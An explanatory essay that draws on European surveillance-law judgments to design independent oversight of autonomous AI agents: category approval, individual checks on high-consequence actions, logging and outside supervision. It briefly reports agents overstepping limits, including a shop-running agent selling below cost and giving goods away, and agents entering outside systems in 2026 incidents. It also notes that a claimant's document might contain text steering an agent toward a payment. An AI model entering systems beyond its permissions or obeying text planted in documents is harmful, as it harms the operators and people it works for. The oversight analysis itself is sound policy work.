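# Designing independent oversight for autonomous AI agents from the safeguards of surveillance law

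## What bulk interception is and what AI agents do

In bulk interception, an intelligence service collects all the traffic on chosen communication links and then searches it, instead of tapping the line of a named suspect. Britain, Germany and Sweden are among the European states that do this, mainly to gather foreign intelligence and to detect threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks. European courts allow it on conditions, and the leading statement of those conditions is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Charities, companies and individuals brought the case after Edward Snowden's disclosures about British and American surveillance. The court held that states may intercept in bulk only under "end-to-end safeguards", which means checks at every stage from the first approval to review after the event.

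An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, run parts of their business and deal with customers. Agents produce far more events than human overseers can look at, a difficulty that judges already know from surveillance cases.

### One email through four stages

Suppose a shipping clerk in Beirut emails a customer in Marseille. Network software splits the message into packets, small units of data that may travel separately along whatever paths are quickest and cheapest, and some of them pass through Frankfurt. Packets travel mostly through fibre-optic cables. A cable may carry several bearers, which are single communication links such as one channel in the fibre, and about 100,000 bearers connect the global internet. An agency that intercepts in bulk first chooses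 which bearers to intercept. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, aimed the larger of its two main systems at a very small percentage of bearers, so "bulk" refers to interception on a chosen link, not to copying the whole internet.

The European Court of Human Rights divides bulk interception into four stages, though it adds that real systems may blur them or run them in a different order. The first stage is the interception and initial retention of data. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, can have providers divert data to it. At DE-CIX, the Frankfurt exchange where networks hand traffic to one another, the usual practice is to mirror everything on a cable. *How the German foreign intelligence agency BND tapped the internet exchange point* reports that the providers cannot check what happens to the copy.

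*Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, describes the next steps. Software sorts the copied data by type, such as streaming or messages, and discards whatever is useless for technical reasons. It then tries to remove the communications of Germans and of people in Germany, which fall under different rules, by looking for signs such as a German internet domain and checking the data against a list of known German identifiers. The government told the judges that the system could match an internet address to a country with 98 per cent certainty. Nobody knows how many domestic messages are mistaken for foreign ones. The clerk's email stays in the data because neither the sender nor the recipient is German.

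At the second stage, software applies selectors, which are search terms that determine which intercepted material an analyst may see. A selector can be a phrase, the name of a chemical, or a technical string of letters and numbers. A strong selector, such as the clerk's email address, points to an identifiable person. If the BND enters that address, its system picks out every intercepted message sent to or from the address or containing it. At this point a search of everybody's traffic can become surveillance of one person, although no one has touched the clerk's computer.

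By the government's count, about 90 per cent of the BND's selectors were identifiers such as email addresses. The government said that about 5 per cent served to gather information on individuals with a view to measures against them, and that for the rest the BND only sometimes knew whose identifier it was. When no selector matches, the system deletes the content of the message. The BND applied no selectors to traffic data, the information about who contacted whom and when, and stored all of it that passed the domestic filter, so it could keep a record of an email that no person ever opened.

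A person first looks at the material at the third stage. GCHQ's analysts ranked the matches by likely value and opened only a small proportion, because the agency could not read them all. BND staff screened their matches by hand for relevance, domestic messages that the filter had missed, and intimate or legally protected content. In 2020, an average of 260 items a day reached the departments that wanted them.

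The fourth stage covers later retention, use and sharing. The clerk's email may be kept for a long time, become a line in an intelligence report, or be shared with another agency or a foreign service. A draft German law would let the BND store up to 30 per cent of the internet traffic it intercepts, including the full text of emails and chats, and would extend retention to 15 years, according to *Germany's Reform of Foreign and Military Intelligence*, a webinar summary by the think tank interface.

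Bulk interception becomes more intrusive as it proceeds. The European Court of Human Rights considers it a fairly minor interference with privacy to copy a message and immediately delete it, and sees the greatest need for safeguards when an analyst reads the content or studies a particular person. The Court therefore requires checks at each stage, not just a warrant at the start, and sets out this requirement in eight criteria.

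Thorsten Wetzling of interface says that in 2020 the BND was already collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at DE-CIX. *Der Spiegel* published the same figure in May 2020, but Janes (2020), a defence publisher, more cautiously describes it as the number of connections the BND *could* access and monitor. It is safer to read the figure as the reach of the system than as a count of stored messages, and a single visit to a web page can open dozens of connections. Filtering reduced the flow to about 150,000 communications, to which the BND then applied more than 100,000 search terms. Even 150,000 is far more than analysts handled, given that 260 items a day reached a department. DE-CIX (2026) reports that its Frankfurt site carried 65 per cent more data in 2025 than in 2021.

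### One agent through one task

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that can take actions. The model writes a request in a set format, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request. Each such action is a tool call. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

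*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a case in which Anthropic gave Claude an office vending machine to run. Claude was told to stock things that employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit, but it had to plan the steps itself. It identified a demand for speciality drinks, found products and adjusted the stock to what people liked. Finding and ordering products usually takes several tool calls, perhaps a web search and a look at a wholesaler's page, which only read information, and then an order, which commits somebody's money.

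When Anthropic repeated the experiment some months later, it added a second agent as chief executive, so software also took over part of the supervision. Delegation between agents has since become ordinary in the company's own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the present stage of development as one in which agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

The shop's results were mixed. In the first trial it lost money, because the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Many of the individual calls could have looked normal, since shops give discounts and place orders, but the problem was visible in the sequence of calls.

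To see a sequence, an overseer needs the agent record, which is the stored log of the agent's instructions, its reasoning text (what the model writes while working out what to do), its tool calls and their results. These records can be very long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation into one of the 2026 incidents in which agents entered outside systems. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). The investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR, spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them.

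Sometimes the developer does not even have the sequence. Many businesses build their own agents on Claude and send requests to it through Anthropic's public programming interface. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of those requests belong to the same piece of work, so it studied tool calls one at a time. It is a little like an agency that holds only some packets of the clerk's email.

Figures for the total activity of agents are indirect. OpenRouter, one service that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies, handled 790 trillion tokens in October 2026. Access keys in its "agentic" category accounted for 76 per cent of that, or about 600 trillion tokens, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). However, tokens measure the amount of text processed, not the actions taken,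 and an agent can read a large amount of text without changing anything.

Agents' tools have changed too. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 agent tools over 16 months. Tools that change something, rather than only observe it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. The number of agents could also grow very fast. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware made over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on today's most capable models.

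### Why the two invite comparison

Few writers have compared bulk interception with AI agents. The similarities below are inferences from the sources on each, and neither the judges nor the AI companies make these comparisons.

Bulk interception and AI agents both involve a large volume of actions. No official could approve the interception of each message, and British judges thought it unrealistic even to list every selector in a warrant. A person can approve each of an agent's tool calls, and many products ask for this, but the practice becomes less common as tasks get longer. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, and it regards these numbers as upper bounds. One explanation it offers for the drop is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

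Human reviewers also stop paying attention. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a software vendor's article, reports figures that Anthropic released when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, its programming agent. Human review caught just 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Users accepted 97 per cent of permission prompts, though that figure alone might only mean that most requests were harmless.

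Both activities are also largely invisible to the people they affect. The clerk in Beirut will probably never learn what happened to the email, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts that states have a legitimate need for secrecy in bulk interception. Someone whose medical file an agent retrieves, or who receives a message an agent wrote, may be equally unaware, even if nobody is hiding anything. The developer often cannot see into its customers' systems. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. Outsiders see even less, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts by acknowledging that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI companies.

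An agency's choice of bearers and selectors determines which messages an analyst can ever open. Similarly, the instruction, tools and permissions that an operator (the organisation that puts an agent to work) gives an agent limit what it can do. An agent with no means of payment, for example, cannot buy anything. An overseer who could never check a million items can still check settings like these, or at least categories of them.

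Bulk interception gathers information, while AI agents act. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted surveillance without specific grounds for suspicion only by an authority that has no operational powers of its own. Agents have such powers whenever their tools can change something, although they seem to use the most drastic ones rarely. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic classed 0.8 per cent as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions.

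The safeguards of surveillance law are independent approval, approved categories of search terms, records at every stage, continuous supervision and later review. The question is what these would require of AI agents, and where the comparison fails. Some argue that regulators should adapt these safeguards for agents. Opponents argue that such safeguards end up legitimising the power they regulate. Others would follow the model of finance instead, with agents overseen by resident supervisors, like those in large banks, and by professional auditors.

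## What courts require of bulk interception

Over several decades, judges worked out what surveillance safeguards must do, starting with cases about tapping suspects' telephones. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only on a clear legal basis, for a legitimate aim such as national security, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". People cannot easily challenge surveillance they do not know about, so the European Court of Human Rights examines whether the system itself contains enough guarantees against abuse.

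### From telephone taps to bulk collection

*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) concerned "strategic monitoring", an earlier German form of bulk interception. The Court assessed it against six safeguards that it had developed for targeted interception in criminal investigations. The law had to define:

1. the offences that could justify an interception order;
2. the categories of people whose communications the authorities could intercept;
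3. a limit on how long the interception could last;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
5. the precautions for passing the data to others;
6. the circumstances in which the authorities could or had to erase the data.

Germany met the requirements. Fifteen years later, in *Big Brother Watch*, the Court's 17-judge Grand Chamber kept the last four safeguards but found that the first two do not readily fit bulk interception. A police wiretap starts with a crime and a suspect, so a law can say which crimes and which people justify one. An agency that intercepts in bulk is often looking for an unidentified threat, such as the early signs of a cyberattack, and may have no offence or suspect to name. For the same reason, the Court considered "reasonable suspicion", which it requires in cases on criminal investigations, less relevant to bulk interception.

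The older cases had not expressly considered how far bulk interception differs from a wiretap. Bulk interception generally targets communications that cross borders, often those of people abroad whom the state cannot reach by other means. The Court also noted that people lived much more of their lives online than they had at the time of *Weber and Saravia*, so the surveillance in that case would have been much narrower.

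In place of the first two safeguards, the law must state the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications. These limits are looser, since national security is an acceptable ground and, under the British system, the circumstances depended on whether a message happened to travel along a chosen bearer. Wiretaps require suspicion, which protects most people from them. Bulk interception has no equivalent requirement, so protection depends more on procedure. The Court gave supervision and review more importance than in wiretap cases for this reason, and because agencies could easily abuse the power and governments must keep much of it secret. States have wide discretion to decide whether to intercept in bulk, but less discretion over how they do it.

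### The test in *Big Brother Watch*

The European Court of Human Rights requires "end-to-end safeguards" for bulk interception. At every stage, someone must assess whether the measures are necessary and proportionate. Under British rules, for example, the person deciding had to ask whether the intrusion was excessive for what it was meant to achieve, and whether the agency could reasonably get the information by less intrusive means. An independent body must also authorise the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its object and scope, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. The Court calls these fundamental safeguards the "cornerstone" of any acceptable system.

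The judges require the authorising body to be independent of the executive, which rules out a minister. It does not have to be a court, though they regard judicial approval as an important protection against arbitrary decisions. The body must know the purpose of the interception and which bearers or routes the agency is likely to tap, so that it can judge whether the choice of bearers suits the purpose.

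Selectors were harder to deal with because agencies use so many. The British and Dutch governments argued that having to explain selectors in the authorisation would make bulk interception seriously less effective. The Court accepted that listing every selector might not be feasible, since agencies also need to choose them flexibly. But because selectors are so important, it required the authorisation to identify at least the types or categories that the agency will use. The Court did not set a standard for how narrow a category has to be. "Email addresses" and "email addresses of suspected arms dealers" are both categories, but the second would restrict an agency far more.

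Even when the category has been approved, the agency must justify each strong selector as necessary and proportionate and carefully record the justification. Someone must then check that justification separately and objectively before anyone uses the selector. The Court calls this prior internal authorisation, so the person who checks may work for the same agency.

Journalists get stronger protection. If a selector is known to be connected to a journalist, or is very likely to bring up confidential journalistic material, a judge or another independent body must approve it first. That body must decide whether an overriding public interest justifies the search and whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. The Court compared such a search to searching a journalist's home or workplace. An agency that comes across journalistic material by accident needs independent approval to go on storing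 and examining it. These rules cover a small group of selectors, and the great majority need approval only by category.

An independent authority must supervise the whole process, from the first authorisation and its renewals, through the choice of bearers and selectors, to the use, storage, sharing and deletion of the material. The authority must be able to assess necessity and proportionality for itself, so the agency must keep detailed records at each stage.

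Anyone who suspects that an agency has intercepted their communications must have an effective remedy. In wiretap cases the Court has often asked whether the authorities tell people afterwards, but it expects little from notification in bulk interception, because national security exceptions would often prevent it and most targets live abroad, where the agency may not be able to locate them. A state can instead open a complaints procedure to everyone who suspects interception, whether or not they have been notified. The body that hears complaints need not be a court, but it must be independent of the executive, conduct fair proceedings, let both sides argue their case as far as possible, and give reasons for its decisions. Its decisions must be binding, including orders to stop unlawful interception and destroy unlawfully obtained material.

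Separate rules cover transfers to foreign partners, because some states now let partner agencies search their systems directly. A state may pass on only material it collected and stored in line with the Convention. Its law must set out when it may do so, and it must make sure the recipient can store the material securely and will restrict further disclosure. The recipient's protections need not be as good as the sender's, and the sender need not obtain an assurance before every transfer. Confidential material, such as a journalist's, requires more protection, and transfers should be subject to independent control.

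The same safeguards must be in place for metadata as for content, although the rules for each need not be identical. The Court was not persuaded that collecting metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. Even when a message is encrypted or reveals nothing of note, data about who contacted whom, when and from where can expose a person's movements and social circle, especially when an agency can analyse it in bulk.

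Finally, the Court makes a "global assessment" of the system. It considers what the law says, how the system works in practice, and any evidence of abuse. Strong safeguards in one area can make up for weak ones in another. For example, the Court was prepared to accept Britain's fairly broad grounds for interception if other guarantees compensated for them.

The European Court of Human Rights organises the assessment under eight criteria. It applied them to Britain and Sweden on the same day, 25 May 2021. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *A-6444/2020* (2025) is a judgment in which that court, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, applied them to Swiss surveillance. All three countries failed overall, for different reasons:

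| The law must clearly define | United Kingdom (2021) | Sweden (2021) | Switzerland (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception | Broad, but acceptable | Met | Met |
| 2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. the procedure for authorisation | Failed: a minister approved, without seeing categories of selectors | Met | Cable: court approval, but no check on strong selectors. Radio: failed |
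| 4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Met, apart from selectors and a vague certificate | Met, although no law required logs | Failed |
| 5. the precautions for passing material to others | Met | Failed: no privacy check before sharing abroad | Gaps, above all for journalistic material |
| 6. limits on duration and storage, and rules on erasure | Met, although the law did not state the actual storage periods | Mostly met: a gap for material without personal data | Failed: storage for up to 45 years |
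| 7. independent supervision, and the supervisor's powers | Met | Met | Failed |
| 8. independent review after the event, and the reviewer's powers | Met | Failed | Failed |

### Britain: recorded reasons without prior approval

Under section 8(4) of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the British law then in force, a government minister (the Secretary of State) issued warrants for bulk interception. More than one official inside the agency first reviewed each application, and the minister had to be satisfied that the interception was necessary and proportionate. A warrant lasted six months for national security and three for serious crime, and the minister could renew it. The European Court of Human Rights thought the internal review was valuable, but the system lacked independent authorisation because the minister was part of the executive.

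The minister also approved warrants without some of the most important details. Warrants described the "sorts of bearers" the agency would tap but did not name them, because the government thought that impractical. The Court did not list this among the fundamental defects, but it did object that applications omitted the categories of selectors, so nobody could assess them when approving the warrant. The minister also issued a certificate describing the material analysts could examine, in terms as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". The Court found such wording too imprecise to meaningfully restrict analysts.

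GCHQ's records of its selectors were much more specific. When analysts added a selector, they chose text from a drop-down menu and explained in free text why the search was necessary and proportionate. GCHQ kept these entries in a searchable record that the independent supervisor, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, could audit. In his 2016 report the Commissioner said he "was impressed by the quality of the statements". Before opening a communication, analysts had to write another justification, mention any likely intrusion on other people's privacy, and say how they would reduce it. Their access lasted for a limited period.

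The Court still considered this insufficient, because nobody except the analyst had to approve a strong selector before it was used. Having to write down a reason may make an analyst reconsider a search, and it gives an auditor something to check. But the auditor reads the reason after the search, when the target of an unjustified search has already lost some privacy. The auditor may also never read it, since the Commissioner's inspectors examined samples of warrants.

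People known to be in the British Islands had more protection, because the minister had to personally authorise any selector used to find the content of messages to or from them. This rule did not cover metadata. The government explained that analysts might make many thousands of metadata queries a week about people in the country, often without knowing who they were, and that waiting for individual approval could make the data useless. The Court did not treat this exception as decisive and gave considerably more weight to whether there was an effective mechanism for checking the choice of selectors, with oversight inside and outside the agency.

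Britain's supervision was strong. The Commissioner had to have held high judicial office, and officials had to give him any document he needed. In 2016 his office inspected all nine agencies that could intercept communications and examined 970 warrants, equal to 61 per cent of the number in force at the end of the year. Inspectors chose a sample, spent days reading the files, and then interviewed staff about anything that needed explaining. Agencies had two months to report back on the Commissioner's recommendations.

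The remedy was also strong. Anyone who believed they were under surveillance could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court headed by a High Court judge. The tribunal could see secret documents and ask a lawyer to argue on behalf of complainants who could not attend closed hearings. It could cancel warrants, order the destruction of records and award compensation, and it published its legal rulings.

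The Court held that these safeguards did not make up for three fundamental deficiencies: interception was not independently authorised, warrant applications did not include the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to individuals were used without prior internal authorisation. It found that the system violated Article 8 and also, because it protected journalists too weakly, the right to freedom of expression. Several judges would have required stricter safeguards.

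### Sweden: approval in advance, but no adequate remedy

Sweden had the independent authorisation that Britain lacked. *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the second judgment of 25 May 2021, examined surveillance by the FRA, the Swedish signals intelligence agency. Before each mission, the FRA needs a permit from the Foreign Intelligence Court. The application must state what intelligence the FRA needs, which bearers it wants to tap, and which selectors, or at least categories of selectors, it will use. The FRA may use selectors that directly relate to a particular person only if they are of "exceptional importance". A permit lasts at most six months, and the court must re-examine all the conditions before extending it. In urgent cases the FRA can issue a permit itself, but the court quickly reviews it and can change or revoke it.

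The permit also controls access to the cables. A separate body, the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, gives the FRA access to bearers only after checking that the access matches the permit, so the agency cannot obtain a narrow permit and then connect itself to other bearers.

The Foreign Intelligence Court works in secret and has never held a public hearing. A privacy representative, who is a judge, a former judge or a lawyer, attends its sessions except in urgent cases. The representative can see all the documents and speak for the public interest, but does not act for any affected individual. The European judges accepted this arrangement as an inevitable result of the need for secrecy.

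The judges also acknowledged that a court asked to approve interception in advance may find it difficult to assess proportionality when an application lists only categories, or when it contains several thousand selectors or technical strings of numbers and letters. Even so, they considered advance approval a significant safeguard. It can stop an abusive or clearly disproportionate operation before it starts, and it sets limits against which supervisors can later check what the agency did. Those limits must be precise enough for a supervisor to notice when the agency exceeds them, but the court does not need to understand every selector to set them.

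Sweden lost because of other defects. The least serious was that no clear rule required the FRA to destroy intercepted material that contained no personal data. More seriously, the law did not require the FRA to weigh people's privacy before sending intelligence to foreign services, or to find out whether the recipient would protect it. The FRA could therefore send deeply compromising information about someone even if it had very little intelligence value. The government replied that foreign services share an interest in secrecy, but the Court did not consider this a sufficient safeguard.

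The third defect was the complaints procedure. The Inspectorate was an active supervisor that carried out 102 inspections in eight years, many of them detailed checks of selectors, and could order the FRA to stop collecting signals or destroy material. But it also investigated complaints from individuals, so it might have to judge its own earlier decisions. It told complainants only that it had carried out an investigation, not what it had found or why. The Court thought this system depended too much on the persistence of officials working out of public view. It pointed to the British tribunal as evidence that a state can protect its secrets and still provide a reliable remedy.

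In both cases the Court also objected that the law did not require some of the agencies' good practices. When analysts searched collections containing personal data, the FRA recorded the selectors, the time, the analyst's name and the justification, but only its internal instructions required this. The Court held that the duty to keep such logs must be in the law. GCHQ kept selected messages for no more than a few months by default, while its published code said only that storage would normally last no longer than two years. The government revealed the shorter periods during the case. The Court said it would have been desirable to include them in legislation or other general rules, and it considered this necessary for metadata. An agency can change an internal practice without telling anyone, and outsiders cannot hold it to a rule they have never seen.

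### Switzerland: five years to repair the system

The Swiss case shows how difficult it can be to get a court to examine such a system at all. In 2017, the association Digitale Gesellschaft and several individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the Federal Intelligence Service to stop intercepting radio and cable communications. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their case in 2019, reasoning that surveillance affected them no more than anyone else. The Federal Supreme Court overturned this decision in 2020. It reasoned that the complainants had to be able to challenge the system because they could not find out about particular measures against them. The Federal Administrative Court finally ruled on the substance on 19 November 2025.

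In Switzerland, a unit responsible for cyber and electromagnetic operations intercepts the traffic and passes results to the Federal Intelligence Service. The judges valued this separation of collection from use because it gives some assurance that domestic messages will not reach the intelligence service, even if the first filter misses them.

A court must also approve cable interception in advance. The application must state the purpose, the cables and the categories of search terms. The court's decision is binding and applies for a limited time. To get an extension, the service must submit what it has found so far, so the court can check whether the results are lawful. The Federal Administrative Court considered this an important safeguard, but it was judging its own work, since its Division I both issues the approvals and decided this case. The procedure does resemble the Swedish one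 that the European judges accepted, but it lacks a privacy representative.

Even with an approval for cable interception, the intelligence service could search for people abroad, including journalists and lawyers, using strong selectors that no second person had to approve. It could not use search terms about Swiss people or companies. Radio interception had no time limit and needed no independent approval, so the service issued its own orders. The Federal Administrative Court regarded this as a fundamental defect.

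Supervision failed mainly because the supervisors could check too little. A specialised control body oversees radio and cable interception. A government ordinance, *Aufsicht über die nachrichtendienstlichen Tätigkeiten*, requires the services to notify it of each new interception order and to send it the complete list of search terms and every later change. The defence ministry proposes the body's members and pays for its secretariat, but may not provide its chair or a majority of its members. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht accepted that the body was independent and had access to all the information it needed. However, the body made only five one-day inspection visits a year and checked results by sampling, so it could not continuously review a significant number of them. It published none of its reports, not even in summary or redacted form. Two other overseers looked only for systematic problems.

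Supervision was harder because neither the unit that collected the signals nor the intelligence service had to log every step. The intelligence service also filed results without checking whether they were accurate and relevant, and it could keep them in its main analysis system for up to 45 years. The intercepted communications themselves could be stored for up to five years, during which analysts could search them again with new selectors. The judges doubted whether the law made these repeat searches sufficiently foreseeable.

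The remedy was also too weak. A person could ask what data the service held, but the service could postpone its answer for reasons of secrecy. Because the service could store data for so long, the delay might be almost indefinite. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner could check the data on the person's behalf, but did so in secret, and the person had no chance to argue and was told nothing about the result.

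Britain had good supervision and a good remedy but no independent authorisation. Switzerland required independent authorisation for cable interception, but its supervision and remedy were inadequate. A global assessment allows strengths in some safeguards to offset weaknesses in others, and the Swiss judges agreed that court approval reduced the harm from unchecked strong selectors. In both countries, however, the safeguards at one end of the process could not make up for those missing at the other.

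The complainants were entitled only to have their own data, and that of their sources and clients, excluded from interception. But neither service argued that it could technically exclude particular people, so the judges concluded that all radio and cable interception in its current form would have to stop. They gave the legislator five years to fix the defects rather than ordering an immediate stop, because interception is important for intelligence, the defects are fixable, and a revision of the Intelligence Service Act was already under way. The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025), confirms that interception must end if the system does not comply by then. In the meantime, the services may continue the surveillance, even though the court found that it violates fundamental rights.

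The five years begin when the judgment becomes final, and the parties had 30 days to appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. Without an appeal, the deadline would fall around the start of 2031. By April 2026 the government had sent parliament its bill to revise the Intelligence Service Act. AG NDG (2026), a working group that campaigns for fundamental rights, wants parliament to abolish suspicionless cable interception and opposes any weakening of controls.

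An earlier draft of the revision, which the government put out for consultation in 2022, addressed part of the problem with remedies. As the Bundesverwaltungsgericht describes it, the intelligence service could postpone an answer only in exceptional cases, and people on whom it held no data could learn this immediately. A court could again review what the data protection commissioner tells a complainant, but the complainant would still not have ordinary proceedings with the rights of a party.

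## The case for applying the surveillance safeguards to AI agents

Since nobody can approve every intercepted message, the European Court of Human Rights placed its safeguards at points that people can still control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people make decisions at defined points in an AI agent's work, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

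The surveillance judgments make this kind of advice much more specific by setting out what an application for approval must contain, which checks must happen before a search, and what a supervisor must be able to examine. An overseer could apply these requirements without understanding how a model works internally, just as Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court can limit an operation without understanding every selector.

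The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so the judgments do not themselves require companies to adopt these safeguards. No published work appears to apply the Court's eight criteria to AI agents. The requirements below are inferences from the judgments, and a legislator or regulator would have to make them legally binding.

### The eight criteria at an insurance company

Suppose an insurer uses agents to read travel claims, ask claimants and clinics for documents, pay most claims and refuse some. The table shows what an approval for these agents could contain. The company and all its rules and figures are invented.

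| The Court's criterion | Counterpart for agents | The invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for interception | Permitted purposes | Settling travel claims, but not marketing or setting prices |
| 2. Circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications | Whose systems and data the agents may touch | The claims system, plus documents from claimants and clinics |
| 3. Authorisation | Independent approval before the agents start | An outside body approves the purposes, systems and action categories |
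| 4. Selecting, examining and using material | How agents choose actions, and who checks them | Agents may read files freely. An employee checks each refusal, fraud report and payment over €5,000 |
| 5. Passing material to others | Limits on passing on results and permissions | A clinic receives only what it needs to answer a question |
| 6. Duration, storage and erasure | Expiry of permissions and deletion of data | Permissions end after six months. Software deletes copied medical files on a fixed date |
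| 7. Independent supervision | An outside supervisor with powers | The supervisor can read any agent record and suspend an action category |
| 8. Review after the event | Independent review with binding decisions | A complaints body can reverse a refusal |

### Purpose, reach and approval

British law allowed bulk interception for national security, for serious crime, and for the country's economic well-being where that also concerned national security. It defined some of these terms further, so that a crime was serious if, for example, a first offender over 21 could expect at least three years in prison for it. An operator that gives its agents' purpose as "customer service" rules out very little. "Settling travel claims" is more useful, because a supervisor could tell that an agent that had started to set prices was outside its purpose.

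Exclusions can also limit a purpose. British prosecutors generally could not use intercepted material in court. Similarly, the insurer could forbid its agents to use medical files for marketing. But the Court warned that narrow grounds protect people only if other safeguards ensure that an agency keeps to them. A stated purpose is therefore mainly valuable as a standard for the later checks.

The second criterion is easier to meet for agents than for interception. The Court found it hard to imagine how a law could define more closely whose messages an agency might intercept, since neither the sender nor the recipient controls the route a message takes. British agencies had to survey communication links regularly, choose those most likely to carry the foreign communications they wanted, and keep other collection to a minimum. But an operator decides which accounts and connections its agents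 receive, so regulators could reasonably expect it to list them and to treat every unlisted outside system as forbidden.

Under the third criterion, an independent body must approve the operation before it starts. The Court did not regard a minister as independent, and the insurer's chief executive and head of compliance would not be either, since both work for the company that wants to use the agents. The body would need to know the purpose, the systems, the action categories and probably the expected volume. It would approve or reject the deployment as a whole, without seeing individual tool calls.

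According to the online law forum Just Security, the Swedish court asks whether the agency considered less intrusive means and whether the benefits outweigh the potential harm before it permits a new operation. A similar rule for agents would have to define what counts as new. Adding a payment tool would clearly count. An upgrade to a new model is harder to classify, because the permissions stay the same while the agent's behaviour may change. Surveillance law gives little guidance on this, because a search for an email address returns much the same messages whichever software runs it.

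### Action categories and high-consequence actions

For AI agents, the fourth criterion concerns how they choose actions and who checks those actions. The case for applying the surveillance safeguards to them depends mostly on extending the criterion in this way.

An action category is a type of tool call that someone can approve as a group, such as reading files or making payments. It limits what an agent may do, much as a category of selectors limits what an analyst may open. A high-consequence action is a tool call that is hard to undo, or that seriously affects an identifiable person or an outside system. It corresponds to a strong selector, which needs its own justification and check before anyone uses it.

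Recent work on agents supports a similar division. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that steps that only read information may need no interruption. For consequential steps, it calls for a checkpoint that can stop the action and a reviewer with an independent basis for judgement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code releases to live systems as irreversible actions. It argues that reviewing them afterwards is not enough if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

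The categories need to be narrow. "Payments" would allow almost anything, while "payments of up to €5,000 to the policyholder's own account" excludes most ways an agent could lose the insurer's money. Software can enforce the narrower version by refusing any other payment, but it could not have reliably enforced Britain's vague certificates.

Actions with serious consequences would need a fuller record. If an agent proposes to refuse a claim, the record should state why a refusal is necessary and why a milder step, such as asking for another document, would not be enough. The agent can write this justification itself, as GCHQ's analysts wrote theirs, but a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any action, so the employee who checks it needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

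*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes showing that employee the operation, its destination and exact details, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request, and the limits of the agent's permission. A prompt that reads only "allow this action?" does not show what authority the person is lending to the agent. Seeing the sources could be particularly important to the insurer, because a claimant's document might contain text that steers the agent towards a payment.

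The insurer's own staff could check most high-consequence actions, as agencies' staff may for strong selectors. Similar to the stricter rule for journalists, there would be a small group of actions that no employee could approve alone, which might include searching correspondence between a claimant and a lawyer.

The comparison is not exact, however. Nearly all of the insurer's agents' actions, even the harmless ones, concern an identifiable person, so copying the definition of a strong selector would put almost all of them into the group that needs individual checks. It would also miss some dangerous actions, such as deleting a database that contains no personal data. The Court's principle that safeguards should become stronger as the intrusion becomes more serious does carry over. But someone would have to decide what "seriously affects" means in each industry, and operators would have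 an interest in a narrow definition.

### Five million tool calls a day

If the hypothetical insurer's agents made 5 million tool calls a day, employees who spent 10 seconds checking each one would need about 13,900 hours, or 1,736 eight-hour shifts, every day. If they checked only the high-consequence calls, say one in a thousand, and spent five minutes on each, the 5,000 checks would take about 417 hours, or 52 shifts. That is 3 per cent of the time, even though each check takes 30 times as long.

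Approval by category can therefore make human checks affordable for a large company, at least on these numbers, but the result depends heavily on the share of high-consequence actions. Anthropic classed 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible. At that rate, the insurer would need 40,000 checks a day, or about 417 shifts. If more than one call in 30 needed a five-minute check, the checks would take longer than a 10-second glance at every call.

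Experience with surveillance does not suggest that the group needing individual checks will always be small. Most of the German BND's selectors were identifiers, many of which would count as strong selectors. But an agency can approve a selector once and apply it to every message that passes, so the number of checks depends on the number of new selectors, not the volume of traffic. Operators could similarly save work by approving some repeated actions together, such as monthly payments to the same clinic, but they could not do this with refusals, where the facts differ each time.

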